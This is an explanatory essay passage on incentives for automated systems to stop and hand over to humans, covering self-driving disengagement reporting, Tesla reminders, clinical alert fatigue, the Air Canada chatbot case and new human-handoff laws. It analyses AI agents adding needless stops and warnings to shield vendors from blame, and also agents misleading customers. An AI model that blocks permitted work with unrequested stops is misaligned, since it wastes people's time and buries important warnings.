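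The main defence of the reports is that the public had little other information. Claims Journal called them the US public's only standardised measure of the technology. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, praised California for publishing the 2018 reports and noted that Arizona, Washington, Michigan and Pennsylvania required no such disclosure. As late as June 2025, San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2025) asked the DMV to include disengagement rates among its minimum measures, alongside collisions, injuries, deaths and cars that get stuck.

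This is a good argument for making companies disclose what happens on public roads, but a weaker one for using miles per disengagement, for which only the reporting form was standardised. San Francisco's proposal was better than the old ranking because a company that reduced its disengagements by taking more risks might have had more collisions.

### What California requires now

In April 2026 the California DMV adopted new rules that replace disengagement reports. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the DMV accepts the industry's argument that many disengagements are routine or discretionary and provide little information about safety. It also describes the old reporting duty as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary ones, which is broader than the old legal definition. Given this mismatch, it isn't surprising that companies also differed on what to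 count.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets out the new requirements for testing.

| What the DMV collects | When it applies | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Failures the car couldn't deal with |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car gets stuck in a travel lane | Stops that endanger or delay other people |
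| Hard braking | The car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Late reactions and needless braking |
| Collisions | A crash in California falls under federal reporting rules | Serious errors |
| Notices of noncompliance | A police officer alleges a traffic violation | Errors that may not cause a crash |
| Miles driven | The company tests in autonomous mode on public roads | How much driving the other figures cover |

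Companies must report the system failures, immobilisations, hard braking and miles every month, starting 120 days after the rules take effect. These measures are a clear improvement because they cover errors as well as stops. They can also reveal over-stopping, because for each hard-braking event the company must report what the car's software identified as the reason for braking, including "no recognized object".

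Companies must report system failures regardless of what would have happened in a simulation, so Waymo can no longer use its old filter. But the company still has to decide whether a malfunction caused the takeover. A car that wrongly predicts that a cyclist will stop may have malfunctioned even if all its parts are working normally, because the definition includes "degraded" performance. A study of the 2021 reports, which Khan and colleagues also review, attributed 69% of disengagements to limitations such as wrong predictions and only 14% to faults. A company that reads the new rule narrowly could therefore leave out most of the disengagements it used to report.

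San Francisco's transport agency pointed out other gaps in the draft rules. SFMTA (2025) objected that virtually no streets in the city have speed limits high enough for the hard-braking rule to apply, although more automated driving had taken place there than anywhere else in California. The final rule kept the 35 mph threshold. The agency also warned that a company might not count a car as immobilised while it waited for remote help, even for half an hour.

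The new rules also don't stop a company from improving its rate by driving on easier roads. Companies must give the coordinates of each system failure, but they only have to report the total miles each car drove under each permit, not the mileage by county and large city that SFMTA had asked for.

### When the stop is a reminder to pay attention

Driver-assistance systems raise the same problem in cars that people already own. The car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. If the driver seems inattentive, the system gives a warning, which counts as a stop even though the car keeps moving. Owners notice these warnings more easily than their benefits, as users do with a coding agent's prompts, so they tend to press the manufacturer for fewer.

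Some Tesla owners hung weights on the steering wheel so that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, would register the weight as a driver's hands. In 2018 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) told one company to stop selling such a device. At the end of 2022 an owner suggested on Twitter that experienced users of Tesla's more advanced system should be able to turn off the reminder to hold the wheel. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, agreed and promised an update. The following summer NHTSA ordered Tesla to provide information about a hidden setting that let drivers go for long periods without a reminder.

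In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars in the US after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. A software update added more prominent warnings and stricter checks on drivers' attention. In April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. It then opened another investigation into whether the update worked. Crashes had continued after the update, and owners had to opt in to one part of it, which they could easily reverse. Such a measure may do little for the drivers who need it most, because they can switch it off if it annoys them.

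In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury considered a crash that happened before the recall. In 2019, a driver using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and reached for it. His car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't suitable for and had done too little to keep them attentive. Tesla blamed the driver, who was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

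In August 2025 the jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The verdict shows that under-stopping can be expensive for a manufacturer, though it doesn't establish how many reminders a car should give, and the jury weighed much else besides reminders. But $243 million is only about $120 for each of the two million recalled cars. If a manufacturer makes $5,000 on a car, losing one sale in forty because reminders irritate buyers would cost about as much. So even one verdict this large may not outweigh the pressure from owners.

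### Rules for publishing a stop count

A regulator or buyer that publishes how often an AI agent stops should publish the agent's errors alongside the count. Finding those errors requires sampling cases in which the agent didn't stop, as in an audit of completion rates. For a test car, this could mean reviewing random hours of video for late takeovers. If stops fall while errors rise, the agent has probably become more reckless rather than more capable.

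Someone other than the vendor should define which stops count before the counting starts, because a small change in wording can greatly change the result, as it can with completion rates in customer service. The safest approach is to have software log every stop automatically and let the vendor add a reason afterwards. Anyone can then leave out precautionary stops, while an auditor can still see how many there were. However, publishing the full log as a score would penalize cautious vendors, so a regulator may do better to keep it for audits and publish only the failures it has checked.

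The record also has to show how difficult every case was, including those without a stop. California's data showed where disengagements happened but not where the uneventful miles were driven. In the earlier example, the rival with the worse overall score had the better car on both streets and freeways, which would have been clear if the companies had reported miles separately for each. A shop can likewise record disputed refunds separately from questions about opening hours.

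The stop count alone is a poor basis for ranking vendors or paying their staff. Small counts are also very uncertain. A company with 10 disengagements in 100,000 miles averages 10,000 miles per disengagement, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 5,400 miles to one every 21,000. Waymo's 8% lead over Cruise in 2019 would have been too small to show whose cars were better even if both companies had driven the same streets and counted disengagements the same way.

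## Spotting stops added to avoid blame: the case of clinical alerts

Published disengagement counts gave self-driving companies a reason to want fewer stops. Fear of blame can lead to more stops, and hospital prescribing software is a well-documented example. The software interrupts doctors with so many warnings that they dismiss most of them, including some about serious dangers.

### How a warning reaches the doctor

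When a doctor enters a prescription, the software checks the drug against the patient's other medicines, recorded allergies, age and kidney function. If it finds a possible problem, it usually opens a warning box. The doctor can change or cancel the order, or override the warning, sometimes after picking a reason from a list. The *override rate* is the share of warnings that doctors override.

A hospital often buys its record system from one company and uses a list of risky drug combinations from another, such as First DataBank. Neither supplier loses anything from a needless warning, but if a dangerous combination is missing from the list and a patient is harmed, a lawyer can trace the gap to the supplier. A supplier therefore does best to warn unless it is certain that the order is safe, as does a vendor that charges a flat fee and isn't worried about cancellations.

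Suppose a list produces 1,000 warnings, of which 20 concern serious dangers. Doctors are so used to needless warnings that they act on only 6 of the 20. A shorter list produces 200 warnings but leaves out 2 of the serious ones. Doctors now pay more attention and act on 9 of the remaining 18. The number of dangerous prescriptions that go through falls from 14 to 11, so patients are safer. But the supplier is worse off. With the long list, the hospital has a record of the doctor seeing a warning in all 14 cases, whereas with the short list the doctor saw no warning in 2 of the 11.

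### How real the legal risk is

Aaron Kesselheim, a physician at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, analysed this problem with several colleagues in the journal *Health Affairs* in 2011. They found that vendors sharply limited how hospitals could modify the warnings because they feared being sued if a hospital removed one that could have prevented a harmful prescription. They reviewed product liability law, which covers harm from defective products, and concluded that a shorter, better-chosen set of warnings would not create a high risk of litigation for vendors, hospitals or doctors. They recommended stronger government regulation and international guidelines on which warnings matter most. In a Q&A with HealthExec, Kesselheim argued that official approval would make vendors less reluctant to change, since doctors who follow federal prescribing guidelines are generally protected from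 liability. He also blamed the culture of both vendors and doctors.

According to Ridgely and Greenberg (2012) in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability*, lawyers were advising vendors that a drug interaction missing from their warnings could become the focus of a lawsuit. Some contracts therefore barred hospitals from changing the severity levels of warnings. Many also made the hospital responsible for the vendor's legal losses, even if its staff had followed the vendor's instructions exactly.

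Ridgely and Greenberg then looked for the lawsuits in a national database of verdicts and settlements. A search for drug interactions produced 22 results, of which perhaps six to eight were malpractice claims against doctors over an interaction. A search for "medical malpractice" produced more than 10,000. Wider searches, which included terms for decision-support software and drug alerts, produced no relevant interaction cases. These results suggest that the risk was small but don't prove it, because the databases may be incomplete and there might have been more lawsuits if vendors had warned less.

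Too many warnings can also create legal risks. A patient's lawyer could argue that the software was defectively designed because it gave so many trivial warnings that the important ones became useless. Ridgely and Greenberg think it is unclear whether vendors risk more by warning too much or too little. Their earlier paper, *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk* (2011), raises a more obvious problem for doctors. The software records every warning a doctor dismisses, and a lawyer can use that record against the doctor even if nobody could have read all the warnings properly.

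Two California cases tested the liability of companies that supply drug information, though both concerned leaflets for patients rather than alerts for doctors. In the first, a family sued First DataBank after a 50-year-old man took his own life soon after starting an antidepressant. The family said the company's leaflet should have included the strongest official suicide warning. Rylaarsdam held in *Rivera v. First Databank, Inc* (2010) that the family hadn't shown that the company owed them a duty. The official warning at the time covered only children and adolescents, and the leaflet did mention suicide.

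The second case went worse for the supplier. Kathleen Hardin went blind and suffered severe scarring after taking lamotrigine, a drug that can cause a dangerous skin reaction. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Hardin v. PDX, Inc.* (2014), her pharmacy, Safeway, had given her a shortened leaflet without the warning about serious and sometimes fatal rashes. The supplier, PDX, had earlier changed its software so that pharmacies could print only the full leaflet. Safeway asked PDX to bring back the short version, and PDX agreed after Safeway promised to cover PDX's legal losses.

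The court allowed Hardin's claim against PDX to go ahead, which required her to show only minimal merit at that stage, and did not decide whether PDX was liable. PDX also argued that federal law protected it as a service that merely passed on other people's information. The court rejected this argument because Hardin was suing over PDX's own decision to change its software (passage reproduced in *Software Manufacturer Denied Section 230 Immunity*). Law360's *Drug Software Co. Loses Calif. Bid To Duck Warning Suit* reports that the state's Supreme Court declined to review the decision. The lawyer Boranian (2014) thinks the court was wrong, because PDX had no relationship with Hardin and no obligation to give her information.

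After *Hardin*, the vendors' fear looks more reasonable than it did in 2011. The trial court had dismissed the claims against the publisher that wrote the full leaflet, but PDX, which helped to shorten it, remained a defendant. The case differs from a hospital switching off a trivial alert, though. PDX had made it possible to leave out a warning about a potentially fatal reaction, and Hardin said the leaflet was the only patient information she considered, whereas a hospital still has a doctor whose job is to know the drugs.

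Federal policy added to the pressure for more warnings. From 2011 the US government paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records, on conditions that included checks for drug interactions. The responsible agency, quoted by Ridgely and Greenberg, replied to complaints about alert fatigue that any remedy would require a critical evaluation of each alert and was beyond the programme's scope. A vendor therefore had to provide warnings but faced no penalty for providing too many.

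Ridgely and Greenberg doubt that legal immunity alone would help, because it would not make a bad system useful. They would prefer that professional associations agree on a national list of important drug interactions, which courts could treat as evidence of good practice. All prescribing software in the Netherlands already used a national database. Alternatively, the Food and Drug Administration could approve the software as a high-risk medical device, which would probably block product liability claims in state courts but cost vendors a great deal.

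### Why doctors override most warnings

Override rates are high in many hospitals, but a doctor who overrides a warning hasn't always ignored it. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors in a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction warnings. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%).

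*Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design and clinical role tailoring* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed three studies that counted both the buttons doctors clicked and the changes they later made to prescriptions. Based on clicks alone, doctors accepted 26%, 40% and 18% of warnings. Including later changes raised those figures to 41%, 66% and 47%. However, the review also cites research that found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of the cases in which the doctor had promised it.

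Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014), in *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era*, found no evidence that doctors who saw more warnings overrode a larger share of them. That share should rise with the number of warnings if fatigue, the usual explanation, causes the remaining overrides. Over four days, 461 doctors in a large teaching hospital system saw 2,455 warnings, only 1.3 each per day on average. They overrode 95.1% of the interaction warnings and 90.9% of the allergy warnings. The number of warnings a doctor saw explained about 3% of the variation in override rates, which could easily be chance.

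Bryant and colleagues conclude that fatigue doesn't seem to contribute to doctors overriding alerts. That is too strong, because the doctors may have learned to ignore alerts years earlier. Also, when almost all doctors override almost every alert, there is little variation in override rates that fatigue could explain.

*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* suggests the opposite. Over three years, the 40 prescribers who had triggered more than 20 kidney-related warnings overrode 90.5% of them, while the other 544 overrode 70% on average. But frequent overriding could be the cause of the extra warnings rather than the result, since a doctor who keeps prescribing a drug after a warning may trigger the same warning again.

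The second explanation is that most warnings are irrelevant, so doctors are right to dismiss them. Researchers can test this by having experts review patients' records. Becker's Hospital Review's *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden* reports a three-year study by Karen Nanji and colleagues at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Doctors there overrode 73.3% of warnings about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs, and about 60% of the overrides were appropriate. If both figures apply to the same warnings, doctors rightly dismissed about 44 in every 100 and wrongly dismissed about 29. The share of overrides that were appropriate varied widely by type of warning. It was only 2.2% for warnings to switch drugs because of the patient's kidneys, and 26.4% for warnings to switch because of age.

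In *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020) found a similar split among more than 16,000 interaction warnings. Doctors overrode nearly 96% of them, and reviewers considered 45.4% of those overrides appropriate. Doctors overrode 87% of the high-priority warnings, and only 0.5% of those overrides were appropriate. Irrelevant warnings can therefore explain many of the overrides overall, but almost none of the high-priority ones.

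The answer also depends on who judges the override. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) covers 38,409 warnings that a large teaching hospital's software classed as very severe. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. A pharmacist deciding whether to contact a doctor may be more tolerant than a researcher reading the record afterwards, and the two hospitals may define severity differently. Nearly half of the warnings were about combining the same two kinds of blood thinner, so improving a single rule could have removed a large share of them.

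Doctors' explanations also support the view that the alerts are irrelevant, though doctors have an obvious reason to defend their decisions. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) found in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that many of the available reasons for overriding an alert were that the warning was inaccurate.

### Evidence for defensive design

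Defensive design, the third explanation, concerns why the software gives so many warnings, rather than how doctors respond to them, as fatigue and irrelevance do. The most useful evidence comes from Brigham and Women's Hospital, which had spent years refining its own system before it bought a commercial one. In *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017) compared the same three months of 2011 and 2015 in three intensive care units.

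| | In-house system, 2011 | Commercial system, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Medication orders | 42,097 | 36,800 |
| Overridden warnings of all four kinds studied | 1,030 | 5,535 |
| Overridden interaction warnings | 326 | 4,566 |
| Share of interaction warnings overridden | 72.9% | 97.0% |

Overrides rose from about 2.4 to 15 per 100 orders. Part of the rise came from the in-house system blocking the most dangerous combinations outright and showing the mildest ones as information, so doctors couldn't override either kind. But the commercial system, which used First DataBank's list, also rated 30 interactions as more severe than the in-house system did, and only 2 as less severe.

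At ten seconds each, the 5,535 overrides would have taken about 15 hours of doctors' time over three months, which isn't much for three intensive care units. The more serious problem is that doctors may stop noticing the warnings that matter.

Wong and colleagues examined the 43 cases where a doctor overrode a warning that two drugs were "contraindicated", meaning they shouldn't be prescribed together, and the patient received both. One pharmacist reviewed the records and found no harm. This is weak evidence of safety, because with only 43 cases the true rate of harm could be as high as about 7%. Edrees and colleagues found 5.1 adverse drug events per 100 overrides. At that rate, the chance of seeing no harm in 43 cases would be roughly one in ten.

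The comparison is consistent with defensive design but doesn't prove it. A supplier that sells one list to every hospital can't match years of local work by doctors and pharmacists, so its list might be too long even if it didn't fear lawsuits. The lawyers' advice and the contract terms are better evidence of motive, especially in the PDX case, where the company agreed to shorten the warnings once someone else had accepted the legal risk.

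A long list of alerts can still be incomplete. *Variation in high-priority drug-drug interaction alerts across institutions and electronic health records* describes tests of 19 systems with simulated orders for the most important drug combinations. Only 69% of these combinations produced a warning, and results varied even among systems from the same vendor. If fear of leaving something out fully explained the long lists, we would expect nearly all these combinations to produce a warning, unless hospitals had switched some off.

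### What shorter lists and severity levels achieved

An early version of the in-house system at Brigham's outpatient clinics interrupted doctors for drug interactions of all three severity levels. The hospital then adopted *tiering*, in which the system blocks the most severe interactions, interrupts doctors for the middle level and shows the mildest without interrupting. Doctors' acceptance of middle-level alerts rose from 10% to 29%. Acceptance of top-level alerts rose to 100%, but only because doctors could no longer override them.

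In May 2015 the clinics switched to the commercial system, which interrupted for every level. Interruptions for drug interactions rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders, and acceptance of the middle level fell to 7.5%. The larger number of trivial warnings on the new list can't fully explain the drop, because acceptance also fell from 29.6% to 8.9% for the antidepressant citalopram and the stomach drug omeprazole, a pair on both lists. The new system also showed warnings later, when the doctor was about to sign the orders, and let the doctor dismiss several with one click.

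The following March the hospital turned off the mildest interaction warnings, which halved the number of interaction warnings overall. Doctors then accepted 12.7% of the most severe ones, up from 9.1%, and 9.2% of the middle level, up from 6.9%. This is some of the better evidence that alert fatigue is real, because the remaining warnings hadn't changed. The effect was small, perhaps because doctors still saw so many warnings of other kinds, such as those about doses and allergies. The total for all kinds fell only from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders.

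Efforts elsewhere to cut unimportant warnings have had mixed results. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied primary care practices that had removed such warnings from their list, and found that doctors accepted 40% of 24,849 interaction warnings. Reviewers judged 68.2% of a sample of the overrides appropriate, although the sample came from the 62 doctors with the highest override rates. The hospitals that Bryant and colleagues studied had also worked hard to cut down their warnings, but their doctors still overrode 93%.

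Across the 39 studies that Hussain and colleagues reviewed, tiering didn't clearly increase acceptance. Their review left out systems that block an order and studies that reported results only for the most urgent warnings after a general change, so it excluded some of the evidence most favourable to tiering. Sending certain warnings to pharmacists, who could then advise the doctor, was the one change that seemed to help. Only four of the studies in that comparison had done this, so the result is uncertain.

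Blocking an order also has risks. Hussain and colleagues mention cases in which it kept patients from getting potentially life-saving treatment in time. Fear of blame affects hospitals as well as vendors. The same paper says hospitals find it hard to justify switching warnings off, partly because of pressure from patient-safety groups.

### Filtering warnings with more of the patient's record

Many needless warnings come from software that checks little more than two drug names. In the hospital with the blood-thinner warnings, false alarms arose because the software ignored measurements such as a patient's heart rhythm and checked for interacting drugs over too long a period. *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* (2021) addresses this with rules that account for the individual patient.

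Allergy warnings are another target. A record may list a penicillin allergy, while a later note mentions that the patient took penicillin without trouble. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) uses such statements to find warnings that are probably false. A language model can read notes that fixed rules can't use, so this kind of filter should become easier to build. There is still little published evidence that AI filters reduce harm to patients, and fewer warnings wouldn't show that they do.

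An AI filter for clinical alerts can be very useful and still expose its supplier to blame. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System* (2022), reviewers found only 7.3% of 382 warnings clinically relevant, though the researchers had chosen drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode. At that rate, 1,000 warnings would contain 73 relevant ones. Suppose a filter removes 80% of the irrelevant warnings and 5% of the relevant ones. Doctors would see about 255 warnings, 27% of them relevant, but the filter would also hide about four relevant warnings. If a patient were harmed after one of those four was hidden, the supplier would have to explain why its software had detected the danger and then hidden the warning.

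A hospital that wants such a filter should therefore agree with the supplier beforehand on how many relevant warnings the filter may hide. The hospital can run it silently at first, so that doctors still see every warning while pharmacists check the ones it would have removed.

### Signs of defensive stopping in an AI agent

**People override most of the stops.** The override rate that counts as too high depends on what a mistake costs. In the coffee machine example, a review costs $8 and a mistake $40, so a group of stops pays for itself if at least one in five prevents a mistake. If staff rightly override 95% of them, the agent is stopping too often. If a mistake cost $4,000, one useful stop in 500 would be enough, provided that people still read the requests. As with approval prompts for coding agents, somebody has to check a sample of the overrides, because a high rate can also mean that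 people have stopped reading the requests.

**The agent treats small and large risks alike.** An agent that asks for the same approval before a $5 refund and a $500 one may be protecting its vendor from complaints about either. To check, the deployer can sort past stops by how much harm a mistake would have done. If the agent is no more likely to stop when the stakes are higher, the vendor may be avoiding blame, or the model may be bad at judging stakes, as some were in the tests described earlier. If the model is the problem, the vendor should be willing to let the deployer add its own severity levels.

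**The deployer can't change the settings.** Some locked settings are reasonable, especially when they protect people outside the contract. A shop shouldn't be able to switch off a check that stops its agent from revealing one customer's address to another. For other settings, the deployer can ask the vendor to turn off a particular stop or explain why it won't. If the vendor agrees as soon as the deployer accepts liability, as PDX did with Safeway, the stop was probably there to protect the vendor.

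**The warnings don't change what people do.** A deployer should check the final decision as well as whether the warning was dismissed, since doctors sometimes dismissed a warning and changed the prescription later. For low-risk cases, it can hide a warning from a random half of its staff and compare the two halves' decisions and mistakes. If there is no difference in a large enough sample, the warning is wasting time.

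A warning's content also often indicates whether it was added to avoid blame. Brigham's in-house system adjusted the usual dose for a patient with weak kidneys and informed the doctor. The commercial system warned that the dose needed to change but didn't suggest a new one. An agent that attaches "please verify this refund" to every case similarly leaves the employee to find the problem. A more useful warning would state that the courier's record shows delivery on day 0, the customer says the parcel stayed with a neighbour for a week, and nobody has asked the neighbour.

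## Finding out who is liable and what the law requires about handing over to a person

The companies that supply hospital warnings issue too many because they fear lawsuits. A vendor of customer-service agents usually has less to fear, because it bears the loss from a wrong answer only if the user recovers the money from the deployer and the deployer then recovers it from the vendor.

### From the user to the deployer

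In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt paid CA$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduction within a week, but didn't get it.

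Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and had carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. Rivers rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada was ordered to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

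The chatbot's answer included a link to a page with the correct policy. Rivers still found Air Canada liable, because he saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. A deployer probably can't rely on a line such as "please verify this answer" either.

Moffatt had also phoned Air Canada on the day of the first booking and asked an employee how large the discount would be. There is no evidence that they discussed applying for it after the flight. Moffatt had reached a person, but had no reason to suspect that the chatbot's answer needed checking.

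The decision has limited legal weight. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as an incremental development of the law on automated tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. The decision also leaves open whether a company can avoid liability through its terms and conditions. Air Canada tried to rely on such terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, and Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, asks whether they would have been enforceable against a consumer anyway.

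Most people wouldn't spend a year pursuing $650. If one in 20 customers misled in this way won a similar award, the airline would pay an average of about $41 per mistake, and the other 19 customers would each lose about $650. Even the deployer may therefore bear only a small part of the damage, which gives it less reason to make the agent stop for a human.

### From the deployer to the vendor

No chatbot vendor took part in the Air Canada case. When a business gets its agent from a vendor, the contract between them largely determines who bears the loss. Suppose the agent in the coffee machine case wrongly refuses the refund, and the customer wins $200 from the shop. To find out whether it can recover the $200 from the vendor, the shop should start with the *warranty*, the vendor's promise about what the product will do. Software vendors commonly promise only that a product will work broadly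 as its documentation describes. If the documentation warns that the agent can make mistakes, one wrong refusal probably doesn't break that promise.

The shop should then look for an *indemnity*, a promise to cover the other party's losses from certain kinds of claim. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Services Agreement and Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service both offered business customers an indemnity against claims that the service infringed somebody's intellectual property. Neither indemnity would cover a wrongly refused refund. An indemnity can also require the customer to cover the vendor, as in the contracts that made hospitals pay for their software vendors' legal losses.

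Even with a valid claim, the shop may recover little. Contracts often exclude indirect losses, which could include future orders lost from angry customers. They also set a *liability cap*, the most that one party can owe the other. The same OpenAI and Anthropic terms capped most liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. If the shop has 1,000 conversations a month and its agent never hands over to a person, its fees at 99 cents per resolution come to about $10,800 a year. If the agent misreads one rule and gives 1,500 customers the same wrong answer, at a cost of $40 each, the damage is $60,000. Under a cap of one year's fees, the vendor would owe at most 18% of that.

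A vendor that runs its agent on another company's model faces similar limits when it tries to recover money from that company.

In the formula for the vendor's threshold, liability is part of k, the vendor's average loss from a wrong answer. If the shop recovers its $40 for only one wrong answer in 400, liability adds 10 cents to k. If the vendor loses nothing else from mistakes, it then earns the most when the agent never stops for a human. Liability alone would bring the vendor's threshold to the right level only if the shop recovered the full $40 for about one wrong answer in nine.

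Making the vendor pay for every mistake in full would lead to too many handovers. If it owed $40 for every wrong answer, it would want the agent to hand over whenever the agent was less than about 98% likely to be right. That would cover all 1,000 conversations, including the 600 in which the agent is 95% likely to be right. The total cost would be $8,000, more than the $7,300 for an agent that never stops. Like a supplier of clinical alerts, the vendor would pay for every mistake but for none of the reviews. This is a reason to limit a vendor's liability, in addition to the obvious one that nobody can accept unlimited risk for 99 cents.

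Leaving the loss with the shop still gives it a reason to correct its help pages and add escalation rules.

### What California requires

California's Right to Human Customer Service Act, or AB 1609, directly regulates handing customers over to a person. The governor approved it on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue across the US. It gives rights to their customers who are individuals with an account address in California. The Act doesn't cover services that are free with an option to pay later.

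The duty begins when a customer asks for a person. During regular business hours, the company must let customers ask in an ordinary way, such as by typing, speaking or choosing from a menu. It must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to arrange a specific appointment within one business day. After the customer reaches someone, the company must also try to keep any further wait under 15 minutes and all waits combined under an hour.

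The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests sent by email, web form or voicemail. Credit reporting agencies and lines used only between businesses are exempt. So are hospitals when they communicate about care or billing, and phone and water services that comply with the state's own service rules. A company doesn't break the law if an emergency or something else outside its control prevents it from complying.

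Only public prosecutors can enforce the Act, so a customer stuck with a chatbot can't sue under it. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. It is unclear from the text whether each stranded customer is a separate violation, so if 1,000 customers asked for a person and never got one, the maximum could be anything from $5,000 to almost $10 million. But a company meets the good-faith test by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance, so one customer's 40-minute wait wouldn't prove a breach.

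Lawmakers softened the bill, according to the drafts collected in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). An early version required human help within five minutes and a process for complaints from customers who couldn't reach anyone. Later versions extended the limit to 15 minutes, required only a good-faith effort to meet it, and dropped both the complaints process and the attorney general's power to write detailed regulations.

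All these duties fall on the deployer. If a vendor's agent ignores a request for a person, the deployer risks the fine and then has to recover the money from the vendor under a contract that caps the vendor's liability. The law may still change what vendors sell, because large deployers will now need a working handoff. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building one into their products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. The pricing claim matches Zendesk's tiered plans but may not apply to Zendesk Unlimited.

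A deployer should also check what its agent does between the request and the handoff. Some agents ask for an order number or a description of the problem before they transfer the customer. The 15 minutes run from the customer's request, so the log should record when the customer first asked, not when the agent agreed to transfer them.

### New York City's proposal

On 20 October 2026 New York City's consumer protection department proposed its own rule and scheduled a public hearing for 19 November. The mayor's administration called it the first of its kind in the country, although California had enacted AB 1609 three weeks earlier. The proposal is broader in some ways. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that it would apply to any company doing business in the city whose customer service system does all or "substantially all" of the communicating.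 That includes older phone menus as well as AI agents.

| | California | New York City (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Any size |
| What triggers a handoff | The customer asks for a person | The customer asks, or the system can't fulfil the request |
| Time limit | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | "Reasonable and timely" |
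| Penalty | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 each time | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500 each time |

The second trigger described in Gold (2026), *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, could help a customer who doesn't know how to ask for a person. Companies would also have to avoid systems that repeatedly send people to useless menus or give irrelevant or incorrect answers. In principle, this requirement covers some mistakes the customer hasn't noticed, but somebody still has to find them.

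According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a company that offers no specified route to a human would be presumed to be acting deceptively and unconscionably unless it proved otherwise. Companies would also have to count the interactions they resolved without a transfer, and the interactions with customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second number is close to a retrial rate, and reporting it would make it harder for companies to present every conversation without a handoff as a success. But 72 hours is too short to catch mistakes that customers notice later. As *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* points out, the required logs also don't establish whether the person who took over fixed the problem.

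### Who benefits from a right to a person

A right to reach a person on request doesn't help customers who never learn that the agent's answer was wrong. Suppose the original shop's agent never stops on its own, and the law makes it hand over to anyone who asks. Of the 150 customers with the most doubtful cases, 100 ask, and reviewing their cases saves $16 each, or $1,600. Another 60 customers with easy cases ask. Each of their reviews costs $8 and prevents $2 of damage on average, for a total net loss of $360. The shop's total cost falls from $7,300 to $6,060, still far above the $4,400 it could reach if its agent stopped in the right cases. If the agent already hands over to customers who ask, as Fin does by default, the law may hardly change the total.

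This calculation leaves out the value that many people clearly place on talking to a person for its own sake. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites a company's survey of 594 consumers in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than get an AI assistant at once. People may behave differently when they are actually waiting, but a deployer should expect some requests for a person to come from customers whose problem the agent could have solved.

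Meeting the 15-minute deadline can be expensive. An employee who reviews 50 conversations in an eight-hour day needs just under ten minutes for each. If a delivery failure makes 40 customers ask for a person at once, each employee can start two conversations within 15 minutes, so the company needs 20 employees. Under the original five-minute limit, it would have needed 40. But if the company gives the customers appointments over the next business day, one employee can deal with them all. The appointment option makes the law much cheaper to obey, but it also lets a company make every customer wait until the next business day.

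### The case for the duty and the objections

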